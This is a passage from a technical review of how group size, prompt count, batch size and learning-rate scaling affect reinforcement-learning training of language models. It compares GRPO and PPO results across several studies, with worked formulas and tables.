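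On hard prompts, the effects of G and P are similar and could both be mostly noise. Each score comes from 1,200 answers, so its standard error is about one percentage point when accuracy is low. With that much error, the best and worst of six equally good runs would typically differ by about 2.5 points. Fitting curves through many evaluations reduces the error, but the difference between 3.1% and 2.2% is still weak evidence that G matters more than P.

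When P, G and M could all vary, the best G again rose with the budget and levelled off. The best P changed unpredictably, with little effect on the score. Cheng and colleagues therefore advise developers to choose G according to the budget, use the smallest P that trains stably, and spend the remaining rollouts on more rounds.

### Mixed groups on hard prompts

It may seem odd that hard prompts favour smaller groups than easy ones, since a small group is unlikely to contain a right answer. The chance that a group is mixed, with both right and wrong answers, is one minus the chance that it is uniform:

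1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For a prompt that the model solves 2% of the time (p = 0.02), this is about 15% with G = 8 and 73% with G = 64. But one group of 64 takes as many rollouts as eight groups of 8. The table shows the expected results of 512 rollouts on prompts of this difficulty.

| G | Groups | Chance that a group is mixed | Expected mixed groups | Expected right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
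| 8 | 64 | 15% | 9.5 | 10.2 |
| 64 | 8 | 73% | 5.8 | 10.2 |

Larger groups are more often mixed, but for the same compute they don't produce more right answers or make it more likely that a particular prompt will ever give a signal. If the model generates eight rollouts for a prompt in each of eight rounds, the chance of at least one mixed group is again 73%, provided that p stays the same.

Cheng and colleagues explain the lower limit on hard prompts in a similar way. Very large groups use much of the budget on prompts that still give little or no signal. With smaller groups, the model can make more updates from the prompts that it sometimes solves.

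On a realistic prompt set, the share of uniform groups falls slowly as the number of rollouts per prompt grows. On about 38,000 mathematics problems, Koyluoglu measured 62% with four rollouts, 48% with eight, 37% with 16 and 31% with 32.

### Splitting a batch of fixed size

Developers often fix the rollout batch at a size that keeps their hardware busy, so doubling the number of rollouts per prompt (G) means halving the number of prompts (P). *Faster Synchronous On-Policy RL via Straggler-Aware Group Sizing* (2026) also fixes the rollout batch when comparing group sizes, so that every run generates the same number of rollouts per update.

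On easy prompts with a batch of 8,192, the best number of rollouts per prompt (G) rose with the number of rounds, and the best number of prompts per round (P) fell. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to repeated passes through the prompt set, which help at first but later lead to overfitting. In 100 rounds, a run with 1,024 prompts and groups of 8 makes 17 passes through the 6,000 prompts, while a run with 32 prompts and groups of 256 covers only about half of them.

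On hard prompts, the best group size G rose, fell and rose again as the number of rounds increased. Cheng and colleagues explain this in three stages. With few rounds, small groups contain too few right answers to learn from, so larger groups do better even though they leave room for fewer prompts. With more rounds, the model starts to overfit to the few prompts that gave an early signal, so smaller groups spread over more prompts work better. With more rounds still, training has stabilised across the prompts, and larger groups help again without reducing coverage.

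This explanation is plausible, but the team did not test it separately. They describe the hard-set results as noisier, and P and G had similarly small effects there. When several splits score almost the same, small errors can change which one scores highest, so the fall and second rise may be due to chance.

### 6,000 prompts or 500

Cheng and colleagues also varied the size of the prompt set, D. With 6,000 easy prompts, larger groups kept helping up to G = 512, which scored best at high compute. With 500 prompts, G = 256 scored best, and a run with G = 512 overfitted. The best group size therefore depends on the prompt set as well as the budget, and a developer with few prompts may gain nothing from larger groups, even with a big budget.

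For the same budget, larger groups mean fewer passes, since passes = N / (G × D). The table shows this for an illustrative budget of 3,072,000 rollouts. The number of passes therefore does not explain why the larger group did worse.

| G | Passes with 6,000 prompts | Passes with 500 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 64 | 768 |
| 64 | 8 | 96 |
| 256 | 2 | 24 |
| 512 | 1 | 12 |

With 500 prompts, the run with G = 512 uses each prompt half as often as the run with G = 256. If the number of passes caused the overfitting, a small prompt set should favour larger groups, but it favours smaller ones.

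Overfitting may depend more on the number of answers trained on per prompt, N / D. At this budget, that is 6,144 with 500 prompts and 512 with 6,000, whatever the group size. Validation scores for every run on the small set would then start to fall at about the same budget. Groups of 512 improve slowly, so their scores would start to fall before they could overtake the smaller groups. Cheng and colleagues give a similar explanation. But two prompt sets are too few to show how quickly the best G grows with D.

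The first column of the table suggests another explanation for the main result. The small-group runs may level off partly because they have used the same prompts too often. On 6,000 prompts, groups of 8 make 64 passes in the time groups of 512 make one, and Tan and colleagues saw overfitting at 100 passes but not at 25. Comparing G = 512 on 6,000 prompts with G = 64 on 48,000 would test this, because both runs would make the same number of passes. The study did not include this comparison, since its largest prompt set had 6,000 prompts.

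Repetition is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Koyluoglu trained Qwen3-1.7B for 250 rounds with 128 rollouts per round, drawing from so many prompts that few came up twice. Using four prompts with 32 rollouts each still led to slightly higher accuracy (41.6%) than using 32 prompts with four rollouts each (40.9%).

### Interference between prompts

In a simple theoretical case, more rounds are better than larger groups. Suppose that there is only one prompt and the model can adjust the probability of each possible answer separately. After M updates, the gap between its reward and the best possible reward is at most about

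a / (G × M) + b / M

where a and b are constants. For a fixed budget, G × M is fixed, so the first term stays the same. The second term falls only when M rises, which favours small groups and many rounds.

At high budgets, the experiments showed the reverse. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to interference, where an update that helps with one prompt can make the model worse at another because all prompts share the same weights. They argue that larger groups spread progress more evenly across prompts.

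As evidence, they compared success rates on the training prompts after equal numbers of rollouts. On the easy set, one run made 16 passes with G = 8 and the other made one pass with G = 128. The model had originally solved each of these prompts 30–60% of the time, but some ended with a success rate of zero, more of them with groups of 8 than with groups of 128. On the hard set, groups of 8 brought some prompts close to 100% but left many others unsolved, while groups of 128 left fewer at zero.

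These comparisons show uneven progress but don't isolate its cause. With the same P, the run with groups of 8 makes 16 times as many updates at a quarter of the learning rate, so its weights can move up to four times as far. This gives it more opportunity to master some prompts and to get worse at others.

GRPO's formula provides another reason why larger groups might lead to more even progress. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, show that the size of a prompt's contribution to the update is proportional to

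√(k × (G − k)) / G

where k is the number of right answers in the group. This is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Averaging it over the possible values of k gives the prompt's expected weight in the update:

| Success rate of prompt | Expected weight, G = 8 | Expected weight, G = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Going from 8 to 64 rollouts per prompt hardly changes the weight of a prompt the model solves half the time, but more than doubles the weight of one it solves 2% of the time. Larger groups therefore shift some of the training towards hard prompts, even when the expected number of right answers is the same.

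A more precise group mean seems to matter less. In one test, Cheng and colleagues generated 256 answers per prompt and used all of them to calculate the advantages, but updated the model on only 64. This run did about as well as one with ordinary groups of 64, and worse than one that trained on all 256 answers. They conclude that the main benefit of larger groups is broader exploration, though the blog version reports that the more precise mean did help somewhat.

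Gradient measurements also suggest that precision is not the main benefit. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared the direction of GRPO's gradient with that of a more accurate reference, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. With the batch fixed at 4,096, groups of 16 scored within 0.015 of the best group size in every setting.

Runs with different mixtures of prompts give the clearest sign of interference. When Cheng and colleagues trained a model only on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts, it became much worse at easy problems. Replacing half the training set with easy problems largely prevented this but lowered the score on hard problems by about 2%. Adding very easy problems did not help, even on very easy test problems. With each mixture, groups of 64 generally did better than groups of 8 at high budgets.

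### Solving more prompts or solving them reliably

Average accuracy can rise because the model solves new problems or because it solves familiar ones more often. Cheng and colleagues used two further scores to distinguish these. Best@k, also called pass@k, counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is right. Worst@k counts it only if all k are right, which happens with probability p^k if each answer is right with probability p. The table shows how the two scores respond to different kinds of progress for k = 4.

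| Change in success rate | Change in best@4 | Change in worst@4 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 20% | 8% to 59% | 0% to 0.2% |
| From 50% to 90% | 94% to 100% | 6% to 66% |

On easy prompts, worst@4 peaked at a larger group size than best@4 did. Even small groups contain right answers to these prompts, so larger groups mainly make the model more reliable. On hard prompts, best@4 benefited from larger groups, while worst@4 peaked at a smaller size.

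The conflict was sharper on problems the model had failed in all 128 attempts. Larger groups raised best@4 at high budgets, but worst@4 was highest at G = 64 and sometimes scored lower with groups of 256. For hard problems, a developer who plans to generate several answers and check them might therefore choose larger groups than one who needs the first answer to be right.

### Record scores and the unit of compute

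To find the best score at each budget, Cheng and colleagues sorted the scores into narrow bins and kept only the points at which a run first reached a new bin. The resulting frontier never falls, because each point is higher than the one before. That is reasonable if a developer can save the best checkpoint and stop. But the frontier leaves out any later decline, so it cannot show on its own whether a split is safe for a longer run.

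Keeping only record scores also favours lucky evaluations. The bins were typically 0.005 wide, while the standard error of a score can be as high as 0.014, so some of the records are probably due to noise. Runs with more evaluations have more chances to set a record. Cheng and colleagues found that using all the points gave the same fitted curve with more scatter, which suggests the selection did not create the overall trend.

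The best group size need not rise just because the frontier of scores does, since small groups could have stayed ahead at every budget. However, the S-shaped curve fitted to the best group size can only rise or level off. It summarizes the easy-set results reasonably well, but it would hide any real decline at high budgets.

Whether compute is counted in rollouts or tokens seems to matter less. Answers tended to become longer as scores improved, so each rollout used more compute at high budgets. When Cheng and colleagues counted tokens instead of rollouts, the best G rose somewhat less steeply with compute but followed nearly the same curve. Neither unit measures how long training takes. The rollouts in one round can run in parallel, but rounds must run one after another, so a developer with many chips and little time has another reason to prefer larger groups.

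### Other models and methods

The best group size varied between models. On easy prompts chosen for each model, it was 64 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct and 16 for Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 512 for the main model. With G = 128, validation scores for Qwen3 and Llama stopped improving or fell while training rewards continued to rise. On hard prompts, Qwen3 was still improving at G = 32. In all three cases, groups larger than 8 did better at high budgets, but a developer could not have taken the best size from the main experiment. The best group size also tended to grow with the budget in runs with PPO and with CISPO, the loss function in ScaleRL, though the team did not retune each algorithm extensively.

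A theoretical analysis reaches a different conclusion about budgets. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, derive a limit on how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one. The limit depends on P and G through

c₁ / P + c₂ / (P × G) + c₃ / (P × G²)

The first term reflects differences between prompts, the second the randomness of the answers, and the third the error from using a group mean in place of the true expected reward. If the rollout batch B = P × G is fixed, substituting P = B / G gives

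(c₁ × G + c₂ + c₃ / G) / B

This is smallest at G = √(c₃ / c₁). This value doesn't depend on B, so the best group size should be the same for any budget.

Zhou and colleagues' experiments do not settle the disagreement. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, groups of 32 did best at all but the earliest checkpoint, but most of the differences were not statistically significant even with five runs per setting. On the harder MATH set, the best group size was 64 with batches of 1,024 and 2,048 rollouts, and 128 with batches of 4,096. That rise agrees with Cheng and colleagues' result. However, each setting had only one run, and all the scores at the largest batch were between 76.7% and 77.6%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that their theory does not predict the rise because it ignores the limited number of prompts.

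Choosing prompts by difficulty can reverse the preference for large groups. Koyluoglu sorted prompts by how often the untrained model solved them, then used the rewards during training to predict which difficulty levels would produce the most varied results. With 128 rollouts per round, this method did best with 32 prompts and four rollouts each, reaching 42.9%, compared with 42.5% for four prompts and 32 rollouts each. Even small groups were often mixed because most of the chosen prompts had medium difficulty. But avoiding uniform groups was not enough to explain the gains, since the share of these groups that the method removed did not correlate with the improvement in accuracy across ten configurations.

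Another alternative is to vary G between prompts. Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, predict the model's success rate on each prompt from recent rollouts, then divide the round's budget to minimise the expected gradient noise. On several benchmarks, this did better than giving every prompt the same number of rollouts.

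## Larger batches compared at equal numbers of samples

ScaleRL's larger-batch run learned slowly at first, perhaps partly because its learning rate was too low. In an August 2026 study, Li and colleagues at Tencent tested how much the learning rate matters. They raised it along with the batch size and compared GRPO runs after equal numbers of rollouts. Runs with batches of 512 to 8,192 rollouts learned about equally well per rollout, while those with larger batches fell behind.

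### Throughput against sample cost

The time a run takes to reach a target score is the number of rollouts it needs divided by the number it processes per hour. A larger batch therefore saves time only if

throughput with larger batch / throughput with smaller batch > rollouts needed with larger batch / rollouts needed with smaller batch

If doubling the batch raises throughput by 25%, for example, it saves time as long as the run needs less than 25% more rollouts.

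Throughput can rise even on the same chips because language models generate each answer one token at a time, and for every token the chips have to read the model's weights from memory. When only a few answers are in progress, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic, so the chips can add a token to many more answers per reading in little extra time. Training doesn't speed up in this way, because the chips can process all the tokens of a finished answer at once, which already keeps them busy.

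For a 110-billion-parameter model split across four chips, Li and colleagues calculate that generating 32 answers together instead of one would make each generation step 2.32 times as long and multiply throughput by 13.8. The gain levels off once arithmetic, or the memory traffic for each answer's stored context, becomes the bottleneck.

The measured gains were smaller, since even the smallest batches kept many answers in progress. In the GRPO runs, going from 128 to 256 prompts per round doubled the rollouts, but collecting them took only 1.53 times as long. Going to 512 prompts quadrupled the rollouts and took 2.93 times as long, so most of the gain came from the first doubling. The weight update time roughly doubled with the batch, from 101 to 209 seconds.

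### Seven batch sizes and one control

In the GRPO runs, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct on 4,853 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts per prompt and one update per batch. They varied the prompt batch size P from 64 to 4,096 on the same hardware. As in *IsoCompute Playbook*, they scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, starting from a reference rate of 10⁻⁶ at P = 128.

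The table shows what each run needed to reach an average accuracy of about 77% on the AIME 2024 and 2025 competition problems. The rollout counts exclude uniform groups, but the hours include the time spent generating them.

| P | Rollouts per update | Updates | Rollouts to target | Hours | Time relative to P = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 | 1.14 |
| 128 | 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 | 1.00 |
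| 256 | 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 | 0.80 |
| 512 | 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 | 0.74 |
| 1,024 | 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 | 0.71 |
| 2,048 | 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 | 1.23 |
| 4,096 | 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 | 1.18 |
| 256, learning rate of P = 128 | 2,048 | 100 | 204,800 | 16.9 | 1.42 |

As P rose from 128 to 1,024, the number of updates fell in proportion, so the run used the same number of rollouts and the higher throughput cut the time by 29%. At P = 2,048, throughput was 30% higher than at P = 128, but the run needed 60% more rollouts. In the control run, doubling the batch without changing the learning rate required 67% more rollouts and 42% more time.

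Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2022), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, call an algorithm batch size-invariant if adjusting other settings can largely compensate for a change in batch size. They show that standard PPO lacks this property because of how it limits the size of policy updates, and that a modified version has it. Li and colleagues' runs used each batch for only one update, and adjusting the learning rate alone was enough over a sixteenfold range of batch sizes.

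The ratios in the table are approximate because the team evaluated the models only at intervals. The P = 256 run counts as reaching the target after 60 updates, when it scored 76.7%, but it scored above 77% only at the next evaluation, after 80 updates. At the same speed, 80 updates would have taken about 12.7 hours, slightly longer than the P = 128 run took. The P = 2,048 run was already at 79.6% when the team counted it as reaching the target, so it had probably crossed the target earlier. If it crossed before its tenth update, it was no slower than the P = 128 run.

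The team reports no repeat runs, and random error in a single evaluation could be close to one percentage point, so the full learning curves are better evidence than the crossing times. The curves for P = 64 to 1,024 stay close together, and the curves for 2,048 and 4,096 diverge from them.

### Where the square-root rule comes from, and where it fails

Adam, the optimizer in these runs, divides the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. When noise makes up most of the gradient, doubling the batch shrinks that size by a factor of √2, so the useful part of each step grows by the same factor. Also multiplying the learning rate by √2 doubles the progress per update, which makes up for having half as many updates.

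If the learning rate is unchanged, the same reasoning predicts that doubling the batch multiplies the number of rollouts needed by √2, or about 1.41. The control run needed between 1.50 and 1.67 times as many; its evaluations were too far apart to give an exact figure. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) makes the related argument that the variance of Adam's noisy steps is proportional to the squared learning rate divided by the batch size, so the square-root rule keeps it constant.

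The square-root scaling rule stops working when the batch is large enough for the true gradient to stand out from the noise. Adam's estimate of the gradient's size then stops shrinking as the batch grows, and further averaging does little to improve the step. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes the rule as only a local approximation.

Li and colleagues' gradient measurements fit this account. From P = 64 to 1,024, the length of the gradient fell almost as 1/√P, as expected when noise dominates. From 2,048 to 4,096, it fell only to 0.823 of its previous value, whereas pure noise would have fallen to 0.707. If the squared length is a constant signal plus noise proportional to 1/B, these figures imply a noise scale of about 30,000 rollouts. McCandlish and colleagues' formula would then predict that, compared with P = 128, reaching the target takes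 23% more rollouts at P = 1,024, 50% more at 2,048 and 100% more at 4,096. The measured increases were 0%, 60% and 60%, which is reasonable agreement for such widely spaced evaluations.

A sweep with a fixed learning rate would have given a critical batch size of only 512 rollouts. That figure comes from putting the control's 100 updates and the P = 128 run's 120 updates into the same formula. A developer who didn't adjust the learning rate would therefore have stopped increasing the batch far too early.

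The largest batches may also have fallen behind for reasons unrelated to noise. At P = 4,096, the model gets only about five updates in 160,000 rollouts, compared with 156 at P = 128. Adam usually moves a weight by no more than about the learning rate in one update. Five updates at 5.7 times the reference rate can therefore move each weight less than a fifth as far as 156 updates at the reference rate. Each update at P = 4,096 also uses 84% as many prompts as the whole training set, so few new prompts are left to add.

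Tuning more than the learning rate might keep results aligned at larger batch sizes. According to *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026), the theory behind the square-root rule for Adam also adjusts how quickly old gradients lose weight in the optimizer's averages. Li and colleagues did not adjust that setting, and they acknowledge that their limited retuning may partly explain the misalignment at large batches. *Two Clocks* (2026) infers a critical batch size that falls as the learning rate rises, so misalignment might have appeared at a smaller batch size if the sweep had started from a learning rate above 10⁻⁶.

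The team found a similar pattern with PPO, using an internal Tencent model, 13,405 prompts and one answer per prompt. Runs with batches of 256 to 2,048 rollouts learned similarly, but a run with batches of 4,096 did not. On the same hardware, increasing the batch from 256 to 1,024 rollouts multiplied generation throughput by 2.29. The largest batch that still gave similar learning was smaller than with GRPO, but the model and tasks differed as well as the algorithm.

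### How much of ScaleRL's slow start was the learning rate?

Khatri and colleagues increased the batch from 768 to 2,048 rollouts, a factor of 2.67, apparently keeping the learning rate at 5 × 10⁻⁷. Under the square-root rule, the rate should have risen to about 8.2 × 10⁻⁷. In theory, keeping the old rate would multiply the number of rollouts needed by √2.67, or 1.63. If the 67% penalty in Li and colleagues' control applied to every doubling, the factor would be about 2.1.

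The gap in ScaleRL was larger than that. If the starting score was 0.3, the fitted curves reach a score of 0.5 after about 3,500 GPU-hours with the smaller batch and 13,200 with the larger one, 3.8 times as many. The learning rate can't explain the whole gap. Even if the additional rollouts in each update had not improved the model at all, the larger batch would have needed only 2.67 times as many rollouts, so each rollout must also have taken more GPU-hours with the larger batch.

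The published figures suggest that a rollout took about 3.4 times as many GPU-hours, averaged over the whole large-batch run, as in the early part of a typical run with the standard batch. If that ratio held from the start, the two runs needed nearly the same number of rollouts to reach 0.5, and the learning rate caused little slowdown per rollout. But answers became longer during the large-batch run, so its early rollouts probably took fewer GPU-hours than its average. The learning rate could therefore account for a slowdown per rollout of anywhere from very little to about a factor of two. Plotting the two runs against rollouts instead of GPU-hours would narrow this range.

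A large batch may also work less well early in training. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (Park, 2026) measured the gradient noise scale in ten Atari games and found that it rose as the agent's behaviour settled. Park therefore starts with small batches, which allow frequent updates while behaviour is changing quickly, and enlarges them later, which improved performance in the games. If language models follow the same pattern, a fixed batch of 2,048 could waste rollouts early in training, even with a well-tuned learning rate, and still be the better choice later.

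### Noise within and between prompts

Li and colleagues also tested whether batch size should be measured in prompts or rollouts. They compared groups of 8 and 16 rollouts per prompt while keeping the total number of rollouts (P × G) at 1,024, and again at 2,048. The learning curves in each pair were similar, so they treat the total number of rollouts as the batch size. This is somewhat surprising, because in theory using more prompts should work better.

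Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, show that the variance of the gradient estimate has two parts:

Var = V_between / P + V_within / (P × G)

V_between measures how much the average gradient differs from one prompt to another, and V_within measures how much it differs between answers to the same prompt. Sampling more answers per prompt reduces only the within-prompt part, while adding prompts reduces both. The formula can also be written as

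Var = (V_within + G × V_between) / (P × G)

For a fixed rollout batch, the variance therefore grows with G and is lowest with one answer per prompt.

Suppose V_within is 40, V_between is 1 and the batch has 128 prompts with eight rollouts each. The variance is 1/128 + 40/1,024 = 0.008 + 0.039 = 0.047, and most of it comes from differences between answers to the same prompt. The table shows the variance for different ways of splitting the 1,024 rollouts, relative to the variance with one rollout per prompt.

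| P | G | Relative variance, V_between = 1 | Relative variance, V_between = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 8 | 1.17 | 2.40 |
| 64 | 16 | 1.37 | 4.00 |
| 16 | 64 | 2.54 | 13.60 |

Going from 8 to 16 rollouts per prompt raises the variance by 17% when V_between is 1 and by 67% when V_between is 10. The 17% increase would be hard to notice in a learning curve.

*Critical Batch Size for LLM Policy Optimization* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, ICML 2026) uses this division to extend McCandlish and colleagues' theory to GRPO. The noise scale, measured in rollouts, is (V_within + G × V_between) divided by the squared length of the true gradient. If V_within is much larger than G × V_between, the noise scale barely depends on G, and only the total number of rollouts matters. In the paper's experiments, within-prompt noise dominated, and the total number of rollouts was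 approximately the relevant batch size. This agrees with Li and colleagues' comparison of group sizes.

Bansal and colleagues also analyze training that uses the same rollouts for several updates. The model changes between updates, which they treat as an increase in within-prompt noise. They measured a substantially larger critical batch size with reuse than without it. Developers could then spread each batch over more chips before losing much efficiency per sample. But a higher critical batch size doesn't by itself mean that the run needs fewer samples, because greater noise also raises the critical batch size.

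### Why one answer per prompt is not best in practice

The theory favouring more prompts assumes that the baseline, the expected reward that the algorithm subtracts from each answer's reward, is equally good however the batch is split between prompts and rollouts per prompt. To test it under that condition, Choi and colleagues calculated each prompt's baseline from eight separate rollouts that did not count towards the batch. For the same number of training rollouts, using eight per prompt consistently gave a noisier gradient than using one. The difference was larger for a mixture of subjects than for mathematics alone, as the formula predicts if prompts from different subjects move the weights in different directions.

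GRPO computes its baseline from each prompt's group of rollouts. With one rollout per prompt, the reward equals the group mean and the advantage is always zero. With two or four, the mean is a poor estimate of the expected reward, and in many groups every rollout gets the same reward. Larger groups improve the baseline but leave fewer prompts in the batch, and the two effects partly cancel. Choi and colleagues' algorithm avoids this tradeoff by predicting the baseline from the model's internal activity, so it needs only two rollouts per prompt.

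*Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested every split of 256 rollouts in powers of two, from one prompt with 256 rollouts to 256 prompts with one rollout each. The tests covered three models of about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, each trained on two sets of mathematics problems. Using 32 prompts with eight rollouts each was best or close to best in all six cases, and beat 256 prompts with one rollout each by 1 to 16 percentage points on test problems. The noise formula alone would predict the opposite, and a weak or missing baseline may explain the difference. In a separate test that trained on only one answer per prompt, adding a baseline computed from a group of eight raised test accuracy by up to 10 points.

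Li and colleagues found that the split hardly matters, but they tested only groups of 8 and 16. They also counted only rollouts from mixed groups, which leaves out one advantage of larger groups, that they are more often mixed. Their sampler favoured prompts that the model solved about half the time, and even groups of eight are nearly always mixed on such prompts.

*IsoCompute Playbook* finds that group size matters, but it counts every generated rollout and includes hard prompts and groups of up to 2,048, so this finding doesn't contradict Li and colleagues' result. However, the noise formula does not explain why groups of several hundred worked best at Cheng and colleagues' largest budgets, since even a small V_between adds considerable noise at that group size.

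### PPO and GRPO with batches of 4 to 4,096

*To Critic Or Not To Critic*, from November 2026, compares GRPO with PPO over a much wider range of batch sizes. PPO's additional network, called the critic, makes the gradient less noisy, but its errors can also push the gradient in a wrong direction. The paper approximates the agreement between the estimated and true gradients as

agreement = c / √(1 + ν / B)

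where ν is the noise scale and c is the best agreement that an unlimited batch could achieve. Suppose GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 2,000, while PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500. With a batch of 100 rollouts, PPO's gradient is better (0.33 against 0.22). With 10,000, GRPO's is better (0.91 against 0.78), because a larger batch removes noise but not the critic's errors.

The mathematics runs trained the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on 10,000 problems, with three seeds per setting. The table gives average accuracy on five benchmarks, in per cent, at each run's best checkpoint. Before training, the model scored 20.0%.

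| Rollouts per update | Rollouts in full run | GRPO | Best PPO version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3,200 | 40.3 | 43.0 |
| 16 | 12,800 | 43.3 | 45.2 |
| 64 | 51,200 | 44.9 | 45.9 |
| 256 | 204,800 | 46.5 | 47.3 |
| 1,024 | 819,200 | 48.3 | 48.1 |
| 4,096 | 3,276,800 | 48.1 | 48.2 |

PPO did better than GRPO with small batches, and GRPO caught up at a batch size of around 1,024 rollouts. But the table doesn't show which batch size makes the best use of samples, because every run made 800 updates and the largest batch therefore used 1,024 times as many rollouts as the smallest. Every run also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, and Li and colleagues' control suggests that using the same learning rate for all batch sizes puts large batches at a disadvantage.

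In the smallest runs, which used just 3,200 rollouts, GRPO doubled the model's score, though some of that gain probably came from learning the expected answer format. Using a thousand times as many rollouts added only 8 more points. Going from 1,024 to 4,096 rollouts per update raised GRPO's accuracy from 55.1% to 56.8% on held-out problems from the training collection but did not improve the benchmark average. In ScaleRL, by contrast, larger batches helped most on outside benchmarks.

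On longer tasks, scores kept improving up to larger batch sizes. The paper also reports results for a 4-billion-parameter model trained to complete tasks by typing commands in a computer terminal, with up to 64 turns per task. GRPO's average score rose from 29.1% with 128 rollouts per update to 32.9% with 512 and 38.9% with 2,048. PPO scored higher than GRPO with 128 and 512 rollouts and matched it with 2,048. One version of PPO scored 33.8% with 128 rollouts and took 91 GPU-hours, while GRPO took 342 GPU-hours to score 32.9% with 512. These runs used only one seed each.

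Measurements on a simulated running robot suggest why long tasks need larger batches. GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 when episodes lengthened from 5 to 200 actions. The robot received one reward at the end of each episode, as a language model usually does in RLVR, so longer episodes spread the same signal over more actions.

### From 32 to 128 prompts

Xie, Hu and colleagues also raised the batch size from 32 to 128 prompts. With eight rollouts per prompt, this increased each batch from 256 to 1,024 rollouts. They summarise the improvement in test accuracy as 0.00 to 0.05, but accuracy fell in one of the six cases.

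| Model and problems | Training accuracy, 32 → 128 prompts | Test accuracy, 32 → 128 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | 0.78 → 0.87 | 0.56 → 0.61 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 0.87 → 0.95 | 0.64 → 0.62 |
| OLMo-2-1B, GSM8K | 0.87 → 0.92 | 0.71 → 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MATH | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.34 → 0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH | 0.63 → 0.76 | 0.33 → 0.36 |
| OLMo-2-1B, MATH | 0.30 → 0.35 | 0.21 → 0.22 |

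The drop for Llama is small enough to be chance, since a score near 0.63 on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems has a standard error of about 0.013. On average, the larger batch raised training accuracy by about 8 percentage points but test accuracy by only 1.5, a difference that is more informative than Llama's drop.

The study reports accuracy by training round. If the runs had equal numbers of rounds, the larger batch used four times as many rollouts and went through the training problems four times as often. That repetition could then explain why most of the gain was limited to those problems. The learning rate stayed at the default of 10⁻⁶, so these runs don't show how much a larger batch would have helped with a retuned rate and the same number of rollouts.

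## Larger batches when each is used for several updates

Li and colleagues made one update from each rollout batch, and the square-root rule kept learning per rollout about the same over a wide range of batch sizes. Many large runs instead split each batch into parts and make an update from each part. *Two Clocks*, an October 2026 study from Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Toronto, tested the same rule with eight updates per batch. Runs with larger batches learned more slowly per rollout, but with ordinary clipping they were less likely to collapse.

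### Why developers split a batch

The time to generate a batch depends largely on the length of its answers, so extra chips can produce more answers but can't finish the longest ones much sooner. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, explain that developers therefore generate a large batch and make several updates from it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) split every 8,192 outputs into 16 parts to speed up training in one 32-billion-parameter run, and *DAPO* uses the same numbers.

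Splitting also reduces the time spent switching between generation and training. Before each round, the system has to copy the new weights into the software that generates answers. For 4,096 updates, *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) counts 1,024 copies with four updates per batch and four copies with 1,024 updates per batch.

The drawback is that the rollouts become stale. By the eighth update, the model has changed seven times since it generated them. For each token, GRPO computes the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that generated it. With *DAPO*'s settings, a token drops out of the gradient if it has a positive advantage and its ratio exceeds 1.28, or if it has a negative advantage and its ratio is below 0.8. This clipping has no effect when each batch gets only one update, because every ratio is 1 at the first update.

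With clipping, some staleness can be harmless. In a GSM8K experiment in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), making 32 updates from each batch of 256 rollouts gave 52–54% accuracy with clipping, about the same as with fresh rollouts, and 46–49% without it. In *RLEP* (2025), making 16 updates from each batch of 512 prompts led to faster learning at first than making eight, but lower final accuracy. Zheng and colleagues found that clipping was not enough for a 30-billion-parameter model that uses only part of its weights for each token. They also had to keep the same parts of the model active for each token throughout the updates.

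### Equal movement, unequal progress

Suppose a batch of B rollouts is split into U updates of b rollouts each, so that B = U × b. Adam divides the gradient by its typical size, so when the gradient is mostly noise, each update moves the parameters along the true gradient by an average distance proportional to η × √b, where η is the learning rate.

The square-root rule sets the learning rate to η = κ × √b, where κ is the same for every batch size b. Movement per update is then proportional to κ × b, and movement per rollout is proportional to κ. For the same number of rollouts, a batch eight times as large gives an eighth as many updates, each moving the weights eight times as far.

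Equal movement doesn't guarantee equal progress. The gradient describes the slope only at the start of a step, and on a curved surface a long step gains less than that slope suggests. For a step of length x, the gain is roughly

slope × x − ½ × curvature × x²

Since x is proportional to b, the loss from curvature grows as b² per update and as b per rollout. Random movement also costs some progress, but this cost per rollout doesn't depend on the batch size. Progress per rollout is therefore r₀ − c × b, where r₀ and c are constants for a given κ. Reaching a total improvement L takes

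N_target = L / (r₀ − c × b) ≈ (L / r₀) × (1 + c × b / r₀)

rollouts, or, with N_min = L / r₀ and B* = U × r₀ / c,

N_target = N_min × (1 + B / B*)

At the critical batch size B*, the run needs twice the minimum number of rollouts. The approximation is accurate only well below B*, and *Two Clocks* treats the formula as a convenient curve to fit at larger batch sizes.

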